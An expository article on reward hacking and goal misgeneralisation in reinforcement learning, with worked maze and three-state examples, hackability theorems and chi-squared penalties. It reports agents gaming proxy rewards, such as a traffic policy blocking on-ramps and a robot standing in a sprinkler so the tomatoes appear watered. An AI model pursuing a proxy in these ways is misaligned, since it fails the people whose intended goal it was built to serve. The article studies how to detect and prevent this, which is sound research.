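# Identifying the intended reward when several reward functions fit the evidence

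## What makes an environment ambiguous between two rewards?

A reward function gives a number to each step an agent takes, high for what somebody wants and low for what they don't. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, trains agents to collect as much reward as they can. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from behaviour. In both, two reward functions can lead to the same behaviour in every situation examined so far but to different behaviour elsewhere. The available evidence then can't show which of them is the intended reward, the one that expresses what the person or designer wants.

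### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

The usual toy example is a maze. Evan Hubinger suggested a navigation task like this in 2019, and Lauro Langosco and colleagues built one for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They altered an existing maze game so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they tested the trained agent with the cheese in random places, it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the task with a mouse and a top-left corner, and their version is precise enough to base the definitions on.

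A state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as where the mouse is. The actions are moves up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the mouse where it was. In this maze each move has only one possible outcome, but in general an action can lead to several next states, each with some probability. The states, the actions and those probabilities make up the environment, which contains no reward. A level is one fully specified version of the environment, with one layout of walls on a 13 by 13 grid, one starting square for the mouse and one square for the cheese. An episode ends when the mouse collects the cheese, or after 128 steps.

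The intended reward pays 1 when the mouse collects the cheese. A proxy reward is a different reward function that an agent learns, or a designer optimises, in place of the intended one; here it pays 1 the first time the mouse steps into the top-left corner. (Because it pays only once, the state must also record whether the mouse has been there before.)

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the policy see the whole level, cheese included, so one policy can head for different squares in different mazes. Its return is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, then

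return = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where the average runs over anything random in the policy or the environment. An optimal policy is one whose return no other policy beats, and there may be many of them. Regret is the return of the best possible policy minus the return of the policy in question.

If the cheese is always in the top-left corner, no maze can separate the cheese reward from the corner reward, whatever the maze's size or the mouse's behaviour. Suppose the maze is a corridor of seven squares, numbered from the left, with the cheese on square 1 (the top-left corner) and the mouse starting on square 4. A mouse that reaches the cheese in d moves gets a return of γ to the power d − 1. With γ = 0.9, the shortest path takes three moves and gives the best return, 0.9² = 0.81. A mouse that first wastes two moves bumping into the wall gets 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so its regret is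 about 0.15. Both mice get the same returns and regrets under the corner reward, because the step that collects the cheese also enters the corner.

### Inferring a reward and training on one

Suppose a person steers the mouse, and an observer wants to know what the person wants. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume that the observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the person's policy, but not the reward. If every state keeps recurring, the observer can learn the policy by watching for long enough, because the share of visits to each state on which the person takes each action converges on the policy. Any uncertainty about the reward that remains once the policy is known is therefore not due to a shortage of data.

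This observer succeeds by predicting what the person will do somewhere else, since copying the person in the same mazes requires no reward function. Cao and colleagues draw on the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when their circumstances change, so a model built on the old rules makes wrong predictions just when someone needs them. If the cheese moves to square 7, an observer who has correctly settled on the cheese as the reward can predict where the person will steer, while one who has settled on the corner will get it wrong.

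A developer rewards a learning agent for collecting cheese in a maze, hoping it will learn to pursue cheese. In the simplest case, everyone knows the intended reward but can't tell which goal the agent will pursue, because the training data fit a reward for reaching the corner equally well. If the agent stays competent in new mazes but heads for the corner, this is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent succeeds if it has low regret, measured by the intended reward, in the levels it meets after training.

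Researchers make different assumptions about what the developer knows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the developer can train in mazes that expose the proxy once something has picked them out, and that the reward signal there is right. They do not assume that the developer can name the proxy or identify those mazes in advance. The assumption about the reward signal is strong, as they acknowledge, because designers often specify rewards badly in the rare cases that matter. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, place tighter limits on the developer. Their developers choose the training objective, the data and the learning algorithm, but the objective can depend only on what the developers observe, and the data can come only from situations available for training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential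 Reinforcement Learning*, turn the same version of the problem into a forecasting task, predicting from an agent's training history what it will pursue in unfamiliar settings.

The observer's version of the problem is much older, and control theorists met it first. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, took a control law as given and looked for every performance index that would make it optimal. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, worked out when two criteria yield the same optimal law under fixed dynamics, which is the situation the mouse is in. In the 1970s, economists took up related questions to recover people's utilities from their choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a standard economic model of repeated choice is equivalent to a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. In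 machine learning, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an early statement of the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which used the name "degeneracy" for the fact that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal.

### Confounded rewards

Two candidate rewards are confounded when the available evidence would look the same under either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) formalize this idea in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, where they call it ambiguity. They model a source of evidence as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the unlimited data it would generate. R₁ and R₂ are confounded exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂).

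Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward will be used for. Let R* be the true reward, R′ any reward that fits the data equally well, f(R) the evidence a reward R would produce, and g(R) what we want to compute from it. Skalse and colleagues count the evidence as sufficient when f(R′) = f(R*) guarantees g(R′) = g(R*). Suppose f returns the optimal policies in mazes with the cheese in the corner. If g is the right behaviour in more mazes of that sort, a learner that has settled on "reach the corner" will still act correctly. If g is the right behaviour with the cheese on square 7, the evidence is insufficient, and more corner mazes would not help. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback within one environment leaves some rewards indistinguishable,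 and that telling them apart often takes a different environment.

In statistics, a confounding variable is a third factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, as age influences both grey hair and heart attacks. Statisticians can adjust for age by comparing people of the same age. Confounded rewards are instead two hypotheses that predict the same observations, with no third factor to adjust for. This is closer to how the term is used in experimental design, where an agronomist who puts a new fertiliser only on the irrigated plots has confounded fertiliser with water, and must plant again to find out which one worked.

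Reinforcement learning also has a term closer to the statistical sense of confounding. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes "policy confounding", in which an agent's policy influences both its earlier and later observations and so creates spurious correlations. Shortcuts based on these correlations work on the agent's usual paths but fail when it leaves them, even in the same environment.

### Two definitions

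Friedl and colleagues call a training environment as a whole ambiguous between the training objective U and another objective Ũ if U and Ũ have the same set of optimal policies for every distribution used in training. A distribution sets how likely each circumstance is, such as how often each maze appears. When the policy can see which maze it is in, it is optimal for a distribution of mazes exactly when it is optimal in every maze that has a positive chance of appearing. An environment where the cheese is always in the corner is therefore ambiguous between cheese and corner. If the cheese is on square 7 in even one maze out of a million, the environment is no longer ambiguous by this definition.

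Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify single levels, and their condition runs in one direction only. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended reward:

{policies optimal for the proxy} ⊆ {policies optimal for the intended reward}

A level is distinguishing if some proxy-optimal policy, meaning one that is optimal for the proxy reward, is suboptimal for the intended reward. It is C-distinguishing if some proxy-optimal policy earns an intended return more than C below the best possible. For example, with the cheese on square 7 of the corridor, the best intended return is 0.81. The proxy-optimal policy of going to the corner and staying there earns 0, so the level is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.81.

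The full name of the category is "possibly distinguishing", and the qualifier is needed because a corner-optimal mouse may still collect the cheese. The mouse can earn the corner reward only once, so touching the corner and then running to square 7 is just as corner-optimal as staying in the corner, and it reaches the cheese on the ninth move for a return of about 0.43. If the cheese is on square 2, the mouse can never reach the corner, because collecting the cheese ends the episode. Every policy then scores zero under the corner reward, so every policy is corner-optimal, including sitting still. This level counts as distinguishing even though any mouse that set off for the corner would run into the cheese.

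Classifying levels one at a time lets a developer count them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write α for the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β for their share in deployment. They worry about the case where α is close to zero and β is close to one. The one-in-a-million maze that removes ambiguity in the strict sense gives an α of 0.000001. The definition does not settle whether so small a share changes what an agent learns, which depends on the training method.

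### Where the definitions disagree

If the cheese stays on square 7 and there is a wall on square 6, the mouse cannot reach the cheese, so every policy has a cheese return of zero and is cheese-optimal. The mouse can still reach the corner, and only policies that begin by going straight there are corner-optimal. Every corner-optimal policy is thus cheese-optimal, but some cheese-optimal policies are not corner-optimal. The level is non-distinguishing, but an environment that includes it is not ambiguous, because the two sets of optimal policies differ.

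| Cheese | Extra wall | Optimal for cheese | Optimal for corner | Same optimal policies? | Every corner-optimal policy also cheese-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | None | Straight left | Straight left | Yes | Yes |
| Square 7 | None | Straight right | Straight left, then anything | No | No |
| Square 7 | Square 2 | Straight right | Any policy | No | No |
| Square 7 | Square 6 | Any policy | Straight left, then anything | No | Yes |

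For a developer, the one-sided verdict is the useful one. A training set made up only of mazes like those in the first and last rows is unambiguous by the two-sided definition. But an agent that always goes to the corner never loses a point in it, because no points are available when the cheese is behind a wall. Friedl and colleagues use ambiguity only as the premise of a theorem, which states that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent with the wrong goal. The theorem still holds, but the danger also exists in some environments that the two-sided definition counts as unambiguous.

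An observer watching a person steer the mouse through that last maze can learn something about the person's goal, even though an agent training there learns nothing about cheese. If the person steers right, the observer can rule out the corner as the goal. If the person steers straight left, both goals remain possible, but the corner is more likely, because someone who wanted the unreachable cheese and picked among the four moves at random would start with three lefts only one time in 64.

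The observer has a different limitation, though, because both definitions compare whole sets of optimal policies and a person displays only one policy. Cao and colleagues point out that a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits whatever the person does. Comparing sets would rule out the constant reward wherever some policies are worse than others under the intended reward, but watching one person can't rule it out. This is why researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually reason about the feasible set, which contains all the reward functions compatible with the evidence and tends to be large.

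Ambiguity is not harmful by itself. A reward of 10 for the cheese instead of 1 leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every possible maze, so it doesn't matter which of the two an agent has learned. Friedl and colleagues therefore add a separate condition. They say that Ũ substantially diverges from U when, under some distribution, all the policies that maximise Ũ are very suboptimal for U. They don't specify how suboptimal "very" is. The corner reward is a doubtful case in the open corridor with the cheese on square 7, since the best corner-optimal policy still collects 0.43 out of a possible 0.81. In a second maze task, from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the proxy is reaching a dish, which ends the episode. When the mouse can reach a dish that is separate from the cheese, no dish-optimal policy gets any cheese.

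## How badly can the best policy for a proxy score on the intended reward?

In a maze without penalties, a policy that seeks a dish instead of cheese and gets no cheese earns the lowest possible score, but a dish is plainly the wrong target. A policy can score just as badly when the proxy is nearly right. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) built a three-state environment in which a small error in the proxy at one state makes its best policy the worst policy for the intended reward.

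### A small error with the worst possible result

The three states are a common state, an instrumental goal and a terminal goal. A person wants a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to reach it. Each step gives a reward of 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and a large amount M at the terminal goal.

The agent can move or stay. In the common state and at the instrumental goal, staying keeps the agent in place. Moving from the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Moving from the instrumental goal always reaches the terminal goal. From the terminal goal, either action always returns the agent to the common state. Marklund and colleagues score a policy by its long-run average reward per step, not by a discounted sum.

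Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends, on average, 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, and no policy does better. The lowest possible average is −1, which the agent gets by moving to the instrumental goal and staying there forever.

Now take a proxy that matches the intended reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it pays 5 instead of −1.

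| Policy | Proxy reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the instrumental goal, then stay | 5 | −1 |

The best policy for the proxy does worse than an agent that never leaves the common state. This would happen even if the proxy gave a reward smaller than 5 at the instrumental goal. Marklund and colleagues derive a condition in a 2025 extended version of the paper, which implies that staying at the instrumental goal is the best policy for the proxy once the proxy reward there exceeds 0.99. An error of 2 is therefore enough, on a scale from −1 to 100.

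Errors of this kind can arise naturally when a state's value is mixed into its reward. A state's value is the reward an agent can expect from there on if it acts optimally, measured relative to the best long-run average. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value because it is one step away from a reward of 100. With the numbers above, its value is about 97 higher than the common state's, and the terminal goal's is about 99 higher. A designer who rewards an agent for reaching a promising position, perhaps to speed up training, mixes value into the reward. A reward learned from people's choices can contain the same mixture, because people choose partly by what they expect to follow.

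Marklund and colleagues call this conflation. Write R for the intended reward, P for the proxy and V for the value. P conflates reward and value if there are a positive number c, a number k and a β above 0 and at most 1 such that

c·P + k = (1 − β)·R + β·V

The numbers c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't change how policies rank by average reward. The degree of conflation is β. The best policy switches when β reaches about 0.02, and the proxy that gives a reward of 5 has a β of about 0.06.

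Their first theorem generalizes this within the three-state environment. For any positive minimum degree of conflation β, every policy that is optimal for the proxy earns exactly −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof works whenever M exceeds 9/β² and ε is below β/3. When β is 0.1, these bounds are 900 and 1/30.

### Why the example is so sensitive

The explanation is geometric. Over the long run, a policy spends some share of its time in each of the three states, and the shares add up to 1. Each policy is therefore a point in a triangle whose corners stand for spending all the time in one state. An agent can reach the corners for the common state and the instrumental goal, but it can spend at most 1 step in 102 at the terminal goal, because each visit requires about 100 steps of waiting. The points it can reach form a very flat triangle along the side joining those two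 corners, and the intended policy is the flat triangle's third corner, just off that side.

The average reward is the sum of each state's reward times its share of time. A reward function is therefore a direction in this picture, and the best policy is the point furthest in that direction. Because the triangle is so flat, tilting the direction slightly moves the furthest point from the peak to a corner. If an agent gives up the intended policy and stays at the instrumental goal, its share of time at the terminal goal falls by about 1 percentage point and its share at the instrumental goal rises by 99. Under the proxy, it loses 0.98 of average reward from the 100 at the terminal goal and gains 4.95 from the mistaken 5 at the instrumental goal.

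Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment sensitive in this way. It has states with a high reward that the agent can't visit often, and it has states with a high value but a reward well below average where the agent can linger. Some video games have both. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues used learned rewards to train agents on Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level. Finishing ends the game and all further reward. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

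Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder whose proxy gives reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves and generates no more reward, so the best policy for the proxy may be to repeat the one-minute exercise forever. Marklund and colleagues have not proved that the two properties are enough in general, since their theorem covers only the three-state example. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real learned rewards.

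### Proxies that can never mislead

Since a small error can do so much harm, a designer might look for a proxy that is safe to optimize without limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when one exists in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two rewards hackable if some policy has a higher return than another under one reward but a lower return under the other. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable, though two policies may still have equal returns under one reward and different returns under the other.

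Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it also leaves out the bedroom, it is hackable, because cleaning only the attic then gets a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two.

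The first proxy is safe only because the robot has just eight policies. It would not be safe if the robot could clean each room with any probability. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 under the owner's reward and 0 under the proxy. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 under both. The proxy therefore ranks the attic policy higher, even though the owner prefers the kitchen policy.

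The same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its return is the sum of each visit count times the matching reward, so for each reward function, one direction of change in the visit counts raises the return fastest. If this direction differs between two reward functions, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. A policy that takes every action at least occasionally can be adjusted to make any small change in the visit counts that the environment permits, so there are always two policies that the two reward functions rank in opposite orders.

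Two rewards can therefore be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return, as a constant reward does. Skalse and colleagues mention only the constant reward in their abstract, but their theorem allows both cases. Considering only policies that are close to optimal, or only those close to deterministic, doesn't avoid this limit, because these sets also leave room for small changes in every direction.

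The gaps between policies in a finite set leave room to change a reward without reversing the order of any two policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for such a set, every reward has an unhackable partner that neither ranks the policies identically nor ties them all. They gradually turn the reward's direction until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. At that point the two policies tie, which does not count as a reversal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, the return can only rise, fall or stay constant, so the first tie would be between all the policies at once.

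Neither result is much use to a developer training a neural network. The network's policy can vary continuously, so the finite case doesn't apply, and building the unhackable partner requires already knowing the intended reward. Hackability is also a poor measure of damage. The proxy that omits the kitchen is hackable over stochastic policies, yet every optimal policy for it cleans the attic and the bedroom and so earns at least 2 out of 3 of the intended reward. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for this sort of reason, and stress that a hackable pair need not lead to actual hacking.

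### Proxies that correlate with the intended reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make a weaker assumption about the proxy. They observe that designers pick a proxy because it tracks what the designers want under some familiar pattern of behaviour, called the base policy. A proxy is correlated if it has a positive correlation ρ with the intended reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less intended reward than the base policy.

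In one traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars share a motorway with human drivers. The intended reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But the policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how a new policy compares with the base policy:

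gain in intended reward ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

Both gains are differences in average reward (discounted, in their version), divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. It equals the new policy's share of visits to each state and action divided by the base policy's share, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. It is zero when the two policies have the same share of visits to every state and action. The bound applies only if the base policy sometimes visits every state and action that the new policy visits.

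The three-state example shows that a policy can do badly on the intended reward even when the proxy correlates highly with it. If the base policy is the intended one, which always moves, the proxy that gives a reward of 5 has a correlation of 0.998 with the intended reward under that policy. The rewards depend only on the state, so a version of the theorem that counts only visits to states applies. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal spends all its time there, compared with 1 step in 102 under the base policy, so χ² is 101. The gain in proxy reward is 0.40 standard deviations and the penalty is 0.60, so the bound allows a loss of up to about 1.97 per step. The actual loss is also 1.97, because the intended reward per step falls from 0.97 to −1.

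The bound suggests what to optimise instead of the proxy alone:

proxy return − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − ρ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The base policy itself makes the right-hand side of the bound zero, so the policy that maximises this objective makes it at least zero and can't earn less intended reward than the base policy. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal scores 5 − 5.94 = −0.94 on the new objective, while always moving scores 1.03. The catch is that λ depends on ρ, and a developer who doesn't know the intended reward has to guess ρ.

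Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, but it usually compares the probabilities of actions and ignores how often the policy visits each state. Small differences in actions can add up to large differences in the states the agent reaches. In a simulation of diabetes patients, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a guarantee like theirs in general.

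They compared the penalties in five environments. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, and the diabetes proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. For the chatbot, a large reward model represented the intended reward and a small one was the proxy. In the tomato-watering gridworld, the proxy also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The table gives the median intended reward over five training runs (higher is better).

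| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | χ² penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not run |
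| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone always did worse than the base policy on the intended reward, while adding the penalty on visits always did better. The penalty closed most of the gap to the intended reward in the diabetes simulation, but only about a ninth of it in the pandemic simulation. These figures are for the penalty strength that worked best, which a developer can't identify without measuring the intended reward.

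In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) calculated the worst intended reward that a given correlation allows and trained policies against that worst case. In five environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. Their calculation also shows that correlation-based methods can't rule out an arbitrarily bad intended reward in states the base policy never visits, because the correlation doesn't constrain the reward there.

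*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy repaired by its method is not hackable in Laidlaw's sense.

### How much a safe proxy has to specify

Regret is a poor guide to whether a result is a disaster, since it measures only the distance from the best possible outcome. In the three-state example, an agent that idles in the common state has a regret of 0.97 and does no harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two other reference points. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what a course of events unrelated to human wishes would be worth, such as a Minecraft world in which random blocks have replaced the player's city. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if

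performance ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

Any harm counts as catastrophic when η is 0, even a robot knocking over a vase, but when η is 1 the agent must wipe out everything that made the existing situation better than an arbitrary one. In a grid world where both values could be calculated, the baseline was 7.8 and the orthogonal value was 0, so performance of 3.9 or less was half-catastrophic (η = 0.5).

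*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), by the same three researchers, uses a similar pair of reference points for a much more ambitious theorem. They consider an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about, and the designer fixes the proxy in advance. One reference point is the best performance a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, an untrained robot that falls over and lies there is useless but harmless. The other is the performance of a capable agent that optimises an arbitrary reward, which they expect to be far worse. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

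To stay above the threshold T, they prove, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the intended reward:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(T, A)

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. A is the average intended reward when the agent optimises an arbitrary reward, plus half a standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference, between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that lands heads with probability A. The factor 1/p appears because, if the designer identifies only one safe outcome, the agent probably can't reach it. The proxy therefore has to cover enough safe outcomes that the agent can reach at least one.

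For a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Those figures don't come from the theorem, and more moderate ones give a much lower minimum. With T at 0.5, A at 0.01 and p at one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which a designer could plausibly provide. D grows only with the logarithm of 1/A, so the requirement becomes prohibitive only if A or p is extraordinarily small.

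The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a designer who learns that one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Without some such assumption, a designer could cover many outcomes with a single rule. A second theorem lets outcomes within a known group share a reward, though different groups remain independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of groups would still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same environments. They leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work, and the case for catastrophe depends heavily on the results. They also suggest that a designer could reduce the burden by correcting the proxy while the agent operates, which the theorem does not allow.

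### When a wrong proxy does little harm

These results all concern a policy that is very good at collecting proxy reward, but many agents collect it less well. In the three-state example, an agent could have some probability at each step of staying at the instrumental goal instead of moving on.

| Average steps at the instrumental goal per visit | Proxy reward per step | Intended reward per step |
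|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 2.99 | 0.00 |
| Never leaves | 5.00 | −1.00 |

An agent that starts out idle and stops improving at the second or third row has helped its owner a lot, even though the proxy is bad. Real training runs can follow a similar path. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments by Ibarz and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues in which the intended reward first rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. Pan and colleagues built their proxies by hand, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

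*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* includes a theorem to the same effect, called Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some limited strength of optimisation with which the agent beats the best uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The theorem doesn't show whether a given proxy is suitable or how strongly to optimise it.

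Weak optimisation can also do harm. Policy gradient methods train an agent by making outputs more likely when they score above its current average. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes how a bad output with a mediocre proxy reward can stall training if that reward is above the average and the agent already produces the bad output more often than the best one. The policy then stays near the bad output for a while, even though the proxy scores the best output higher.

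Whether a wrong proxy does harm also depends on the environment. In the three-state example, if the probability of leaving the common state rises from 0.01 to 0.1 with the same faulty proxy, always moving earns 8.75 per step by the proxy, more than the 5 for staying at the instrumental goal. The proxy and the intended reward then have the same best policy, so testing the agent in that environment would reveal no fault. The proxy's best policy switches from staying to moving when the probability passes 1 in 19, or about 0.053.

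An environment can therefore closely resemble the test environment and still fall on the wrong side of the threshold. If the probability drops from 0.06 to 0.05, an agent that keeps optimising the proxy will start staying at the instrumental goal and earn −1 per step where it could have earned 4.5. An agent whose policy was frozen after training at 0.06 would keep moving and lose nothing. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a firmer guarantee for a related problem, in which the reward is right but the agent plans with slightly wrong transition probabilities. It derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation can't occur.

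Keeping the agent close to known behaviour, as Laidlaw and colleagues do, protects against a wrong reward even when no one knows where the error is. How useful this protection is depends on the base policy. If the base policy in the three-state example stayed in the common state, the guarantee would cover only that behaviour, and an agent that kept to it would never collect the 100.

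## Which differences between rewards can behaviour never reveal?

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assumed that a person acts optimally in a known environment, and gave linear inequalities that a reward satisfies if and only if the observed policy is optimal for it.

### The feasible set

Suppose each state has its own reward, which the agent collects on every step it spends there. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

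(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

R lists the reward for each state. P_π is the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows the observed policy, P_a is the same table when it takes action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the observed policy, which is the reward there plus the discounted rewards of all later steps. Multiplying by P_π or P_a averages these values over the states the agent might reach next.

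Each inequality requires that, from a given state, following the policy is at least as good as taking action a once and then returning to the policy. Oh derives this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* from the rule that an optimal policy always takes an action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted future value. The immediate reward is the same for every action, so it cancels and only the values of the next states matter. Checking single departures is enough, because a policy that no single departure can improve is optimal.

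In a corridor of three squares, a person can press left or right, and pressing against an end wall leaves them in place. The episode never ends, and γ is 0.9. The person always presses left, so they walk to square 1 and stay there. If the squares give rewards of R₁, R₂ and R₃ per step, the squares' values are 10R₁, R₂ + 9R₁ and R₃ + 0.9R₂ + 8.1R₁.

| Square | What pressing right once would do | Inequality |
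|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move to square 2 | R₁ ≥ R₂ |
| 2 | Move to square 3 | 1.9R₁ ≥ 0.9R₂ + R₃ |
| 3 | Stay on square 3 for another step | 0.9R₁ + 0.1R₂ ≥ R₃ |

If square 1 has a reward of 1 and square 2 has a reward of 0, square 3 can have any reward up to 0.9. The person will walk away from square 3 whether they like it almost as much as square 1 or detest it.

Each inequality keeps the rewards on one side of a flat boundary, so the feasible set has flat sides. Amin and Singh also bound every reward above and below, which makes the set a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) treat policies as points and rewards as directions. A reward is feasible if no policy lies further in that direction than the person's policy.

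The all-zero reward satisfies every inequality, because it makes both sides zero. Kim and colleagues exclude it by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all states and actions. This doesn't help much, because a constant reward can still satisfy all the constraints. They warn that software for solving the inequalities may return this constant reward, depending on how it breaks ties.

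### Changes that leave behaviour alone

If the episode never ends, adding the same number c to the reward of every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. This can fail in the cheese maze, because collecting the cheese ends the episode. With γ at 0.9 and no time limit, a bonus of 0.2 per step would give a mouse next to the cheese a return of 1.2 for collecting it and 2 for never collecting it.

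Adding a constant to every reward also leaves soft-optimal behaviour unchanged. Kang shows this for the economists' version of the model, in which a random shock to each option's payoff explains why people don't always choose the best one. If the shocks have a non-zero average, every action's value shifts by the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change.

Multiplying the reward by a positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but it changes a soft-optimal policy. In the standard model, the odds of taking one action over another are e raised to the power of β times the difference in their values, where β measures how decisive the person is. With β at 1 and a difference of 1 between two actions, the person takes the better one 73% of the time. Doubling the reward raises this to 88%. An observer who knows β can therefore work out the scale of the reward, but one who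 doesn't can learn only the product of β and the scale, because doubling the reward changes behaviour in the same way as doubling β.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). A designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

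R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where action a takes the agent from s to s′. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. After discounting, the terms added at the first three steps are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first part of each line cancels the second part of the next. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. The return of every path from s₀ therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies can't change.

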